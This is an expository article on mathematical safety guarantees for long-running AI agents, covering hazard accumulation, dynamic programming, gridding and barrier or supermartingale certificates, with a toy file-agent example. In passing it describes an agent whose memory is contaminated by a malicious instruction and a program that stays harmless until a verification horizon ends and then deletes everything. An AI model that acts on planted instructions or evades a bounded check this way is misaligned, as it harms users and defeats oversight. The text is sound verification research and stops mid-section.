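# Can safety guarantees for persistent AI agents extend beyond a fixed horizon?

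## What would it mean to guarantee that a never-ending agent is safe?

A safety guarantee for an AI agent is a mathematical bound on the chance that the agent causes some specified harm. Every such bound has a horizon, the number of steps over which it holds. The horizon may be fixed, at 1,000 steps for example, or unlimited, so that the bound holds for as long as the agent runs. A fixed horizon is enough for a program that does one job and exits, but it may not be enough for a persistent agent, an AI system that carries its memory forward and keeps acting with no set end.

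OpenAI's Dots have been available to $20-a-month subscribers since December 2, 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that they can browse, send email and make purchases unprompted through the accounts a user connects. Meta's agent Muse, which launched in September, keeps working after its user closes the app, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse*. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). One sample job in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* is to keep looking for sales leads as the user's business grows. That job has no last step, so any horizon someone picks for it is arbitrary.

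### States, transitions and two probabilities

In the mathematical model, the state is everything about the agent and its surroundings that the model uses to predict the next step. For an agent that handles files, the state might include the folders it can open, the contents of its memory and the user's latest request. At each step the agent takes an action and the state changes, partly at random. The model assigns each possible next state a transition probability, written P(s′ | s, a), which is the chance of landing in state s′ after action a in state s. Once the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) is fixed, the probabilities no longer need to be listed separately for each action, and a single table gives the chance of moving from each state to each other state.

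Such a table is adequate only if the model has the Markov property, which means that, given the current state and action, the earlier history adds nothing to the prediction of the next state. Companies sell persistent agents on their memory, and Meta advertises that Muse can act on details a person mentioned only once. The standard way to preserve the Markov property for such agents is to count the memory as part of the state. The conversation that put a detail into memory then isn't needed to predict the next state. This makes the set of states far larger, because two agents with the same folders open but different notes are now in different states.

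Some states count as harm, and together they form the unsafe set. Let τ be the step at which the system first enters the unsafe set, with τ = ∞ if it never does. The two quantities at issue are then:

- the risk within T steps, P(τ ≤ T)
- the risk ever, P(τ < ∞)

*Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) studies the probability that a system moving in continuous time under random noise stays in a safe region throughout an interval of length T. One minus that probability is the risk within T. The safe region is defined by a function of the state that is zero or above inside the region and negative outside. The paper distinguishes the probability of staying safe under the current controller from the highest probability that any controller could achieve. Someone deciding whether to leave a particular agent running needs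 the probability for the current controller, since the agent may be less safe than the best controller would be.

The risk that an agent fails within T steps never decreases as T grows, and its limit is the risk that the agent ever fails. A bound on the risk of ever failing therefore also holds for every fixed horizon. But a bound for one fixed horizon doesn't limit the risk over longer ones. An agent with a 1% risk of failing within 1,000 steps may have a 1% risk of ever failing, or a 100% risk.

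### What a guarantee is relative to

Both probabilities depend on the chosen states, transition probabilities and list of harmful states, as well as on the agent, so the bound is only as good as those choices. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) includes this dependence in its definition of a guaranteed safe system, which must have a quantitative guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world around it, and the safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable proof or bound that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

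Their formal version closely matches the notation above. A policy maps the whole history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action, so it can use memory freely. A world model takes only the current state and action, which is the Markov property again. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the number falls in a permissible range. For a persistent agent, the number could be the risk within T steps or over all time, and the permissible range might be anything below 0.01.

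The world model in this definition returns a set of probability distributions rather than just one. This matters for agents that deal with people, because nobody has trustworthy probabilities for what a user will type next or what a stranger will put in an email that the agent reads. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the model include a set of possible behaviours for each person, and that the verifier check the specification against every one of them. The resulting bound holds for the worst behaviour in the set. It will usually be looser than a bound from a single estimated distribution, but it does not fail just because that estimate was wrong.

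The specification can be the hardest part to write. Control engineers routinely write specifications for robots and drones, where harm may just mean a collision or leaving a region. For a general assistant, Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts far outside the conversation, and people disagree about the edge cases. Restricting the task makes the specification easier to write. A programmer could specify in an afternoon that "the agent never deletes a file outside its working folder", though this leaves out most of what a user would mean by harm.

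Dalrymple and colleagues offer several replies to the objection that the world is too complex for any adequate model. A model can include its own uncertainty, so that a shaky model yields a weak guarantee. An AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably would itself be evidence that accurate models are possible. And every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. The last reply is persuasive, but the argument from capable planners is less so for long runs. An agent that plans well over a day needs a model that is accurate for only a day, and that model may sit inside a neural network where no one can inspect it. The definition requires the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification, which is demanding for an agent that will still be running next year.

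### How small risks add up

The hazard at step t, written h_t, is the chance of entering the unsafe set at that step, given that it has not happened yet. An agent gets through T steps without harm only by getting through each of them, so the hazards combine by multiplication:

P(no harm within T steps) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T)

Suppose the hazard is 0.001 at every step, so each step is 99.9% safe. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of no harm is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the risk of harm is about 63%. As T grows, the chance of no harm shrinks to zero, so harm at some point is certain. At one action a minute, this agent would be more likely than not to do harm within twelve hours. Keeping the risk below 1% over a full year at that pace would require a constant hazard of about 2 in 100 million, and harm would still be certain eventually. Wang and colleagues similarly point out that risk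 can accumulate even when a controller keeps a system inside its safe region with high probability at each moment.

A constant positive hazard thus rules out any useful bound on the risk that the agent ever fails. Even a falling hazard may not be enough to give one, as a comparison of three hazards that all start at 0.001 shows.

| Hazard at step t | Risk within 100 steps | Within 1,000 | Within 10,000 | Ever |
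|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.001 | 9.5% | 63.2% | 99.995% | 100% |
| 1/(t + 999) | 9.1% | 50.0% | 90.9% | 100% |
| 0.001 at first, then 1% smaller at each step | 6.1% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

An agent with hazard 1/(t + 999) is certain to cause harm eventually, even though its hazard falls steadily towards zero and is less than a tenth of its starting value by step 10,000. The hazard that shrinks by 1% a step also never reaches zero, yet more than nine in ten agents with that hazard run forever without causing harm.

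If every hazard is below 1, the chance of never failing is positive exactly when the sum of the hazards is finite.

Suppose the sum of the hazards is infinite. For any hazard h, 1 − h is at most e^(−h). Multiplying these inequalities for the first T steps shows that the chance of no harm within those steps is at most e^(−(h₁ + … + h_T)). As T increases, the sum grows without limit, so that chance goes to zero.

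Now suppose the sum is finite. Then the hazards after some step N add up to less than one half. If an agent reaches step N without failing, its probability of failing later is at most this remaining sum, so it has a better than even chance of never failing. The chance of reaching step N is also positive, because it is a product of finitely many positive numbers. The agent's overall chance of never failing is therefore positive.

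The inequality used in the finite case also gives a quick estimate here, since the total risk over an endless run is at most the sum of the hazards at every step. For the hazard that shrinks by 1% a step, the sum is 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, or 10%, which is close to the true figure of 9.5%.

This arithmetic limits what testing can establish. Dalrymple and colleagues consider an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without its test driver intervening. Its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles, provided that conditions stay the same. They doubt that conditions will stay the same, because human drivers may behave more aggressively around such vehicles once they are used to them, and powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations. Even if conditions never changed, testing alone could not support a guarantee over an unlimited horizon. A system with zero hazard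 would run for a million steps without failure, but a system with a constant hazard of one in ten million per step would do the same about nine times in ten. The probability of eventual failure is 0% for the first system and 100% for the second. No finite amount of testing can rule out every constant hazard above zero, so an unlimited guarantee has to come from an argument about how the system works.

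Errors in the world model accumulate by the same rule. Dalrymple and colleagues give the simple case of a policy proven to meet its specification over n steps in a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. One should then believe that the policy meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.0001, this lower bound is 90% for 1,000 steps, 37% for 10,000, and practically zero for 100,000. The bound is pessimistic, because a wrong prediction need not lead to harm. But if ε stays constant, the bound over unlimited time is zero, even with a flawless proof that the agent never does harm in the model. For this method to give a bound above zero, the model's error probabilities would also need to have a finite sum.

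### A running example

The methods can be compared using a very simple agent that handles files for a user, one operation per step. At any time, the agent is in one of a few states. In Normal, it works with ordinary permissions. In Elevated, it has extra permissions, such as the right to delete files in shared folders. In Harm, it has destroyed something the user needed. The probabilities are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

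In the endless version the agent has no way to finish:

| From | To Normal | To Elevated | To Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Elevated | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

The stopping version adds a permanent state, Stop, in which the agent has shut down for good. Only the row for Normal changes:

| From | To Normal | To Elevated | To Stop | To Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
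| Elevated | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.01 |

These tables are the world model. The specification is a limit on the probability of reaching Harm, the only state in the unsafe set. Harm has no row because what happens after the agent reaches it doesn't affect that probability.

Even a model this small relies on the Markov property, which implies that an agent on its fifth consecutive step in Elevated is no more likely to do harm on its next step than one that has just arrived. That would be false if, for instance, the agent had read a malicious instruction three steps ago and stored it in its notes. The modeller would then have to split Elevated into two states, one for clean notes and one for contaminated notes, and give each its own row.

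The agent can reach Harm directly only from Elevated, with probability 0.01 at each step. The hazard at any step is therefore 0.01 times the probability that the agent is in Elevated just before it, given no harm so far. An agent in Stop counts as unharmed. Both versions start in Normal. A step-by-step calculation that works backwards from the end of the horizon gives the risk of harm within T steps. The risk of harm ever occurring depends on whether the hazards have a finite sum, and therefore on the effect of Stop being an absorbing set, which is a set of states that the system never leaves once it enters.

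## How does dynamic programming bound risk over a fixed number of steps?

Dynamic programming computes the risk over T steps from the risk over T − 1 steps, which it computes from the risk over T − 2 steps, and so on down to zero steps. *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Abate, Prandini and colleagues, 2008) works out the method for systems that combine switches, such as a heater that is on or off, with continuous quantities such as temperature. The same calculation works for a model with three states, where it fits on half a page.

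### The backward recursion

Write r_n(s) for the chance that a system now in state s is in the unsafe set already or enters it within the next n steps. With no steps left, r₀(s) is 1 if s is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. For every larger n:

- r_n(s) = 1 if s is in the unsafe set
- r_n(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) · r_{n−1}(s′) otherwise, where the sum runs over all possible next states s′

The risk in a safe state is the average risk of the possible next states with one fewer step left, weighted by the transition probabilities. The risk is 1 in every unsafe state, so a run counts as a failure once it enters one, even if the system later recovers.

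If the model is right, the recursion gives the exact risk. The system moves from a safe state to exactly one next state, so the chance of harm is a sum with one term for each possible next state. By the Markov property, the chance of harm from s′ in the remaining steps is r_{n−1}(s′) no matter how the system got there. The calculation uses no sampling or inequalities. Abate and colleagues prove the same result for continuous states, where an integral replaces the sum. They also run the recursion on the probability of staying safe, and show that this probability and the probability of harm always add up to 1.

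For the endless version of the file agent, the risk with no steps to go is zero from both Normal and Elevated. With one step to go, the risk is 0.01 from Elevated and still zero from Normal, because the agent can't go directly from Normal to Harm. With two steps to go, the risk from Normal is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the risk from Elevated is 0.79 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.012. With three steps to go, the risk from Normal is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.012 = 0.0021. A computer can repeat this calculation for larger numbers of steps.

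| Steps to go | Risk from Normal | Risk from Elevated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.0021 | 0.0132 |
| 100 | 0.104 | 0.114 |
| 1,000 | 0.671 | 0.675 |
| 10,000 | 0.99999 | 0.99999 |

After the first few steps, the starting state matters very little and the hazard settles at about 0.0011 per step, so this agent behaves almost exactly like the constant-hazard agents that are certain to do harm eventually.

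A similar averaging argument gives the mean time to harm. Let m_N and m_E be the mean number of steps from Normal and from Elevated. Each is one step plus the average over the next state:

- m_N = 1 + 0.9 m_N + 0.1 m_E
- m_E = 1 + 0.79 m_N + 0.2 m_E

The mean time to harm is 900 steps for agents that start in Normal and 890 for those that start in Elevated. The mean somewhat overstates how long a typical agent lasts, because a minority of agents last a very long time and raise it. Half of the agents that start in Normal have done harm by step 624.

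The recursion also takes little computation because it merges all histories that end in the same state. An agent that moves between two safe states has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible harmless histories over 1,000 steps, far too many to list, but the recursion needs only a few thousand multiplications.

### Choosing the safest or the most dangerous action

So far the agent's policy has been fixed. If a controller can choose among several actions, the recursion takes the smallest average over the available actions:

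r_n(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · r_{n−1}(s′)

Dynamic programming can find the safest policy one step at a time because the current risk is a weighted average of later risks, so lowering a later risk can never raise the current one. It records the action that minimises risk for each state and each number of steps left, and the resulting table is the safest policy. Abate and colleagues show that such a policy always exists when the number of actions is finite.

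Taking the maximum instead gives the risk under the most dangerous controller. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) uses this quantity to illustrate its algorithms. The maximum suits an agent whose decision rule nobody can write down, because it bounds the risk for every rule the agent might follow, as long as the model includes every action the agent can take.

Suppose the file agent, when in Elevated, can either carry on as before or hand back its extra permissions, which always returns it to Normal. Handing them back at the first opportunity minimizes the risk, which is then zero from Normal at every horizon. Always carrying on maximizes the risk and gives the values in the table above. At 1,000 steps, the best and worst controllers differ by 67 percentage points, so a user who knew only the list of actions would know very little about this agent's risk.

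### Heating two rooms

In a case study by Abate and colleagues, two rooms each have a heater, but only one heater can run at a time. The goal is to keep both rooms between 17.5 and 22°C for 60 ten-minute steps, or ten hours, while the surroundings are at 6°C. At each step the controller chooses to heat room 1, room 2 or neither. A command to switch settings works with probability 0.8, leaves the setting unchanged with probability 0.1, and switches to the third setting instead with probability 0.1. Random disturbances also push the temperatures up and down.

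The state consists of the heater setting and the two temperatures. The recursion returns the safest policy and, for each starting state, the chance that this policy keeps both rooms in range throughout. From the most favourable starting temperatures, that chance is at least 0.97. The region of starting states that meet a required safety level shrinks as that level rises, and it is lopsided because unheated rooms cool down. Near its edges, a delayed switch or an unlucky disturbance is enough to take a room out of range.

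This guarantee is real but modest. It holds for only ten hours, in a system with two temperatures, three heater settings, and known physics and noise.

### Cutting continuous states into a grid

The method needs every transition probability and enough storage for one risk per state. An agent's memory alone can make this impossible. If the agent may or may not remember each of 100 facts, the table of risks needs at least 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰.

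Temperatures take infinitely many values, so an exact table is impossible even for one room. The usual remedy is gridding. *Approximate model checking of stochastic hybrid systems* (Abate, Katoen and colleagues, 2010) divides the safe region into cells and picks a representative point in each. It computes the probability of moving from that point into every other cell, and merges everything unsafe into a single absorbing state. This produces a finite model of the real system, called an abstraction, and the recursion runs on it as before.

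The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In the tests, each room has a heater that is on or off, and the grid divides each room's temperature range into five bands. Each extra room therefore multiplies the number of states by ten.

| Rooms | States in the grid model | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.08 seconds |
| 2 | 101 | 0.21 seconds |
| 3 | 1,001 | 12.6 seconds |
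| 4 | 10,001 | 32 minutes |
| 5 | 100,001 | 10.8 hours |

A current computer would be much faster than the Pentium 4 used for these timings, but it could handle only a few more rooms. Extending the horizon adds almost no computing time compared with adding rooms. With two rooms and a finer grid, the whole procedure took 1.53 seconds for 10 steps and 1.66 seconds for 5,000.

The bound on the grid's error grows in proportion to the number of steps, T. Abate, Katoen and colleagues prove that the grid's answer differs from the true probability by at most TKδ, where δ is the diameter of the largest cell and K depends on the size of the safe region and on how sharply the transition probabilities change from one starting point to another. Each backward step replaces every point in a cell with the representative point, which shifts the answer by at most Kδ. The error from the previous step carries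 over, but averaging can't make it larger, so the total error after T steps is at most TKδ.

Keeping the same guarantee over a horizon ten times as long thus requires cells a tenth as wide, which means ten times as many cells in one dimension and 100,000 times as many in five. The bound is also very loose. Even for the one-room test in the table, it is far above 1, which guarantees nothing about a probability. The timings are therefore for uncertified estimates, and certified answers would need much finer grids.

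Using finer cells only where they are needed helps somewhat. Soudjani and Abate, in *Adaptive and Sequential Gridding Procedures for the Abstraction and the Verification of Stochastic Processes*, repeatedly split the cell with the largest local error. In their tests on systems with two to four dimensions, this always took fewer cells than a uniform grid to meet the same error threshold. They ran adaptive grids in up to six dimensions, but over only 10 steps.

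The error need not grow in proportion to T if the abstraction includes its own uncertainty. In an interval model, each transition probability is a range that covers every point in the cell, and the recursion uses the worst values in that range. For a two-dimensional system, *Efficiency through Uncertainty* (2019) found that the largest error of such a model levelled off as the horizon grew. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of verification tools, describes another tool, SySCoRe, whose error also does not grow linearly with the horizon.

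Scaling to more dimensions has proved harder. Eleven of the twelve benchmarks in that comparison have at most 11 continuous variables, and the other is a linear system with 50. Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, learn interval models from observed transitions and store the probabilities for each coordinate separately. Their method used up to 23 times less memory than a standard interval model, but it requires the noise to be independent across coordinates, and their largest test was a four-dimensional robot. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, call dynamic programming intractable in general for high-dimensional systems and instead use certificates that bound the recursion from above without solving it.

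### After the last step

Even when dynamic programming computes the risk over T steps exactly, the risk over T + 1 steps can be much higher. For example, a program that counts down for 1,000 steps and then deletes everything has a risk of 0 within 1,000 steps and 1 within 1,001, so a developer who picked T = 1,000 would certify it as perfectly safe.

Optimising for a fixed horizon can make the period afterwards more dangerous, because harm after step T is not counted. *Reachability Analysis for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Amin, Abate and colleagues, 2006) computed the safest policy for a one-room thermostat over 600 one-minute steps. Starting from a random temperature in the range, the policy kept the room between 70 and 80°F with probability 0.991, and between 74 and 76°F with probability 0.802. For most of the run, the policy switches the heater on well before the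 room gets close to the lower limit. At minute 599, if the heater is off, the policy leaves it off unless the room is almost at the limit. This is the right choice if nothing after minute 600 matters, but the room can then start minute 601 close to the lower limit with the heater off.

In the two-room study, the policy also changes noticeably only in the last few steps. Abate and colleagues conclude that using the first step's rule at every step would be nearly as safe. Doing so would remove most of the end effect in that system, but the probability they computed still covers only the ten hours.

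As the recursion continues, its values climb towards the risk of ever reaching harm, but *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) notes that there is no straightforward general way to tell whether the current values are close to that limit. Software commonly stops when the values barely change from one step to the next, and Quatmann and Katoen show that this can give inaccurate results. On a small example with a true probability of 0.75, two widely used tools, PRISM and Storm, returned 0.7248, even though the user had set the precision to one in a million. Because the values approach the true risk from below, stopping too early underestimates the risk. In the endless version of the file agent example, a stopping threshold of 0.002 would halt the calculation after three steps and give a risk of 0.0021, when the risk of ever doing harm is 1.

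A sound method also needs an upper bound. Interval iteration, which Quatmann and Katoen describe as the existing remedy, runs a second copy of the recursion. Its risk estimates start at 1, except in states from which harm is impossible, and fall towards the true value as the first copy's estimates rise. On the example that both tools got wrong, interval iteration got the right answer after about 300,000 iterations.

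In the stopping version of the file agent, Stop is the only state from which harm is impossible, so the upper bound after n steps is 1 minus the chance that the agent has reached Stop by step n. Starting from Normal, a calculation over 100 steps puts the risk of ever doing harm between 2.41% and 3.38%, and one over 200 steps puts it between 2.44% and 2.45%. The endless version has no such state, so the upper bound stays at 100% however many steps the calculation covers.

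## How can a single function bound risk over unlimited time?

The backward recursion works through a horizon one step at a time, so it can never finish an unlimited one. A barrier certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state, low where the system starts and high where it does harm. One checks how the number can change in a single step from each state. If every state passes, the resulting bound on risk holds for runs of any length.

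### When nothing is random

Friction can only take energy out of a pendulum, so a pendulum released from rest at 30 degrees never swings past 30 degrees. This argument doesn't require calculating the pendulum's position at each moment, which helps with a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another), whose motion can be chaotic. The seminar talk *The Treachery of Certificates* (Neustroev, 2026) uses energy in this way to show that a double pendulum eventually comes to rest.

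Prajna (2005), in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, gives general conditions for proving safety. For a system that moves in continuous time without randomness, a barrier certificate is a function B of the state such that:

- B is zero or below in every starting state
- B is above zero in every unsafe state
- B never rises along any path that the system can take

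Suppose some run got from a starting state to an unsafe one. B would be zero or below at the start and above zero at the end, so it must have risen on the way, which contradicts the third condition. No such run exists, so the states where B equals zero form a barrier that no run crosses. The third condition concerns only B's rate of change in each state, which follows from the system's equations of motion. If outside disturbances can affect the system, the condition has to hold for every disturbance in an allowed set.

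A harmful run would have to cross the barrier, and checking the function's rate of change only there is sound if the function is strictly falling at the barrier. The check can fail if the function is only required not to rise, as an example from Prajna shows. A point moves to the right at speed 1 from position −1, and every position from 1 upwards is unsafe. The function B = x³ is negative at the start and positive on the unsafe set. Its rate of change is 3x², which is zero at the barrier x = 0, so B is not rising there, but the point still crosses the barrier and reaches the unsafe set after two units of time.

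Certificates of this type can handle more than toy problems. Prajna mentions a successful application to a NASA life support system with six operating modes and ten continuous variables. He also proves the converse that, under some technical conditions, every safe system without randomness has a barrier certificate, though someone still has to find it.

### Fair and unfair games

Random noise often has no upper limit, so a long enough streak of bad luck could push a system across almost any barrier. Under a worst-case analysis, nearly every system would count as unsafe. The solution is to let the function rise on some runs, as long as it does not rise on average.

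The mathematics comes from gambling. Jean Ville developed it in his 1939 thesis, and he describes it in a 1955 account of his work, published in English as *Summary of the scientific work of Mr. Jean Ville* (2009). A gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each coin flip, redistributes the stakes according to how the earlier flips came out. In a fair game, the gambler's expected capital after the next flip equals the present capital, which makes the capital a martingale. In an unfavourable game it may be lower but never higher, which makes the capital a supermartingale. Ville's inequality applies to any supermartingale M that never goes below zero. For every level λ above zero:

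P(M ever reaches λ or more) ≤ E[M₀] / λ

A gambler who starts with £1 and cannot borrow therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever holding £20, even with unlimited time to play. The older Markov inequality gives the same 5%, but only for the gambler's capital at one moment chosen in advance. Adding up 5% for each of 1,000 moments would give a useless bound of 5,000%. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) describes Ville's inequality as strictly stronger than Markov's.

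The ban on borrowing is essential because, with unlimited credit, the gambler could bet £19, double the stake after every loss, and be certain of reaching £20 eventually. Ramdas and Wang explain in *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) that a supermartingale that can go negative needs extra conditions on when play stops or on how far it can range.

Harold Kushner brought this idea into the study of noisy control systems, notably in his 1967 book *Stochastic Stability and Control*. *Some Basic Ideas in Stochastic Stability* (Kushner, 1974) summarises it for economists. If V is a non-negative function of the state of a Markov process, and its expected value one step after any state x is at most V(x), then the values of V along a run form a supermartingale. For a run starting at x, the chance that V ever reaches λ is then at most V(x)/λ. Kushner stresses that a calculation about single steps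 gives a result about entire paths.

Prajna, Ali Jadbabaie and George Pappas turned this into a method for verifying safety in 2004, and in 2007 they presented it alongside the worst-case method in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*. For a system that moves in steps, a supermartingale certificate is a function V with two levels, a and b, where b is greater than a. It satisfies four conditions:

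- V is zero or above in every state
- V is at most a in every starting state
- V is at least b in every unsafe state
- from every state outside the unsafe set, the expected value of V after one step is at most its present value

The chance that the system ever enters the unsafe set is then at most a/b.

### A certificate checked by hand

The stopping version of the file agent has a certificate with a = 0.03 and b = 1.

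| State | V | Expected V after one step |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Normal | 0.03 | 0.85 × 0.03 + 0.10 × 0.045 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.03 |
| Elevated | 0.045 | 0.79 × 0.03 + 0.20 × 0.045 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0427 |
| Harm | 1 | no check needed |

The function's expected future value never exceeds its current value, so an agent that starts in Normal has at most a 3% chance of ever doing harm. For an agent that starts in Elevated, a is 0.045 and the bound is 4.5%.

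The model is small enough to solve exactly. Let p_N and p_E be the true risks from Normal and Elevated, each an average over the next state:

- p_N = 0.85 p_N + 0.10 p_E
- p_E = 0.79 p_N + 0.20 p_E + 0.01

The first equation gives p_E = 1.5 p_N, and substituting this into the second gives p_N = 1/41, or about 2.4%. The bound of 3% is higher because the certificate has slack in Elevated, where V is 0.045 but its expected next value is 0.0427. The exact risks, together with 0 for Stop and 1 for Harm, also form a certificate with no slack in any state.

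The values in the backward recursion never exceed the certificate V, however many steps the recursion runs. They start at 0 in safe states and 1 in Harm, and V is at least that large in every state. If the values are at most V at one step, averaging them over the next state gives at most the expected next value of V. That expected value is itself at most V, so the bound also holds at the following step.

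Kushner points out that the bound V(x)/λ can be exact. For the file agent, entering Elevated means that V reaches 0.045, so the bound on the chance of ever entering Elevated from Normal is 0.03/0.045, or two thirds. The true chance is also two thirds, because an agent leaving Normal is twice as likely to go to Elevated as to Stop.

### Why the bound holds for all time

The general proof tracks the value of V along a run and freezes it when the system first does harm. Let X_t be the state at step t, and let τ again be the step of first harm. The stopped process M_t equals V(X_t) up to step τ and V(X_τ) at every later step.

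1. M is a supermartingale. Before step τ the system is outside the unsafe set, so by the fourth condition the expected next value is at most the present one. After step τ, M stays constant.
2. The expected value of M at any step N is therefore no higher than its starting value, which is at most a.
3. Every run that has done harm by step N has an M_N of at least b, because M froze at the value it had on entry to the unsafe set. Every other run has an M_N of at least zero. The expected value of M_N is thus at least b × P(τ ≤ N).
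4. Combining the last two steps gives b × P(τ ≤ N) ≤ a, so P(τ ≤ N) ≤ a/b. The right-hand side does not depend on N. As N grows without limit, the left-hand side approaches the risk of ever doing harm, so that risk is also at most a/b.

The same argument proves Ville's inequality, with τ as the first step at which a supermartingale reaches λ. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare events, gives the proof in this form. Step 3 requires that V never be negative, because very low values on harmless runs could otherwise cancel out the high values on harmful ones, just as the gambler's possible debts offset the near-certain win.

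### Why the process has to stop

Step 3 also depends on freezing V. Suppose the user restores the lost files from a backup and the agent goes back to Normal. Without the freeze, V would drop from 1 to 0.03, and no one could tell from its value at step N that the agent had done harm.

Neustroev gives another reason, which also applies to certificates with a target that the system should reach. The conditions on a certificate do not limit how V changes after the system enters the target or the unsafe set. If V rises on average from there, its values along the unstopped run are not a supermartingale, and Ville's inequality does not apply.

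Many models need a further stopping rule because they cover only part of the space in which the system can move. Prajna freezes any run that leaves the modelled region. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2025) does much the same and traces the convention to Kushner's book. A run that leaves the region without having done harm counts as safe from then on.

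Ending the analysis when the system leaves the model can hide a lot of risk. In one of Oumer and colleagues' examples, a number x halves at every step and receives normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. It starts between 2 and 2.3, the unsafe band runs from 1.6 to 1.9, and the model covers values from 0 to 3. Within several steps x is close to zero, and the noise soon takes it below zero and out of the model. If the run continued, the noise would eventually push x into the unsafe band with probability 1, although the wait would be astronomically long. To bound harm in the real system, the modeller has to count leaving the model as harm or bound the chance of leaving. The file agent would leave its model if, for example, it gained access to an email account that the table of states omits.

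### A certificate is not a supermartingale

A certificate is a function that assigns one number to each state, so it is not itself a supermartingale, which is a random process that unfolds over time. Neustroev makes this point on a title slide by captioning the graph of a certificate "Ceci n'est pas une supermartingale" ("This is not a supermartingale"), after Magritte's painting of a pipe. Getting from the function to the process also requires the system's dynamics, an account of what is known at each step, and a stopping rule.

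One certificate can therefore produce several supermartingales, depending on when the process freezes. It can freeze when the system enters the unsafe set or as soon as V reaches b, which can happen earlier if some safe states also have high values. Both choices give the bound a/b.

Changing the dynamics can invalidate the guarantee. In the endless version of the file agent, the expected value of V after one step from Normal is 0.90 × 0.03 + 0.10 × 0.045 = 0.0315, which is above its current value of 0.03, so the values that certify the original agent don't certify this one. Adjusting them wouldn't help, because the endless version's transition probabilities require values of at least 1 for Normal and Elevated, which would show only that the risk is at most 100%.

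### Proving that the agent also reaches a goal

An agent that does nothing may be safe, but its user presumably wants it to finish a job. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) introduces a certificate that covers both safety and reaching a target, called a reach-avoid supermartingale. The main change is to the fourth condition, which now requires the expected value of V to fall by at least a fixed amount ε at every step until the system reaches the target or V reaches the unsafe level b.

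V starts at no more than a and cannot go below zero, so it cannot keep falling by an average of ε per step forever. The mean number of steps before the system reaches the target or V reaches b is at most a/ε. By Ville's inequality, the chance that V reaches b first is at most a/b. So with probability at least 1 − a/b, the system reaches the target without doing harm.

For the file agent, let the target be Stop. The earlier certificate doesn't qualify, because the expected value from Normal stays at exactly 0.03. Raising V to 0.04 in Normal and 0.055 in Elevated fixes this. The expected values after one step are then 0.0395 and 0.0526, so V falls by at least 0.0005 per step on average. An agent that starts in Normal shuts down without doing harm with probability at least 96%, and its mean running time is at most 0.04/0.0005 = 80 steps. The true figures are 97.6% and about 22 steps. The new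 certificate proves that the agent finishes, but it raises the bound on harm from 3% to 4%.

Nobody can pick such values by hand for a complicated system. Neustroev says that checking a candidate is easy and that the bottleneck is finding a good one. Žikelić and colleagues train one neural network as the controller and another as the certificate, and *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) aims to learn both together for systems in continuous time. Training can penalise a network for breaking a condition at a sampled state, but the network might still break it between samples. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, therefore divide the state space into boxes and compute bounds on the certificate and its expected rate of change that hold throughout each box. If a box fails the check on the rate of change, the program splits it into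 smaller boxes and checks those.

A reach-avoid guarantee ends when the system reaches its target, which is a serious limitation for an agent that must keep working afterwards. Neustroev and colleagues add another pair of levels inside the target to bound the chance that the system leaves it again. Their model assumes a resting point inside the target where the noise vanishes. That may be reasonable for a balanced pendulum, but an assistant that keeps receiving emails has no obvious resting point of this kind.

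### Checking every k steps

Requiring V not to rise on average at every step rules out some functions that do not rise on average over two or three steps. For example, if V in Elevated is 0.046 instead of 0.045, the original certificate for the file agent fails because the expected value after one step from Normal is 0.0301, slightly above its starting value. After two steps, the expected value is 0.0299 from Normal and 0.0424 from Elevated, both below their starting values.

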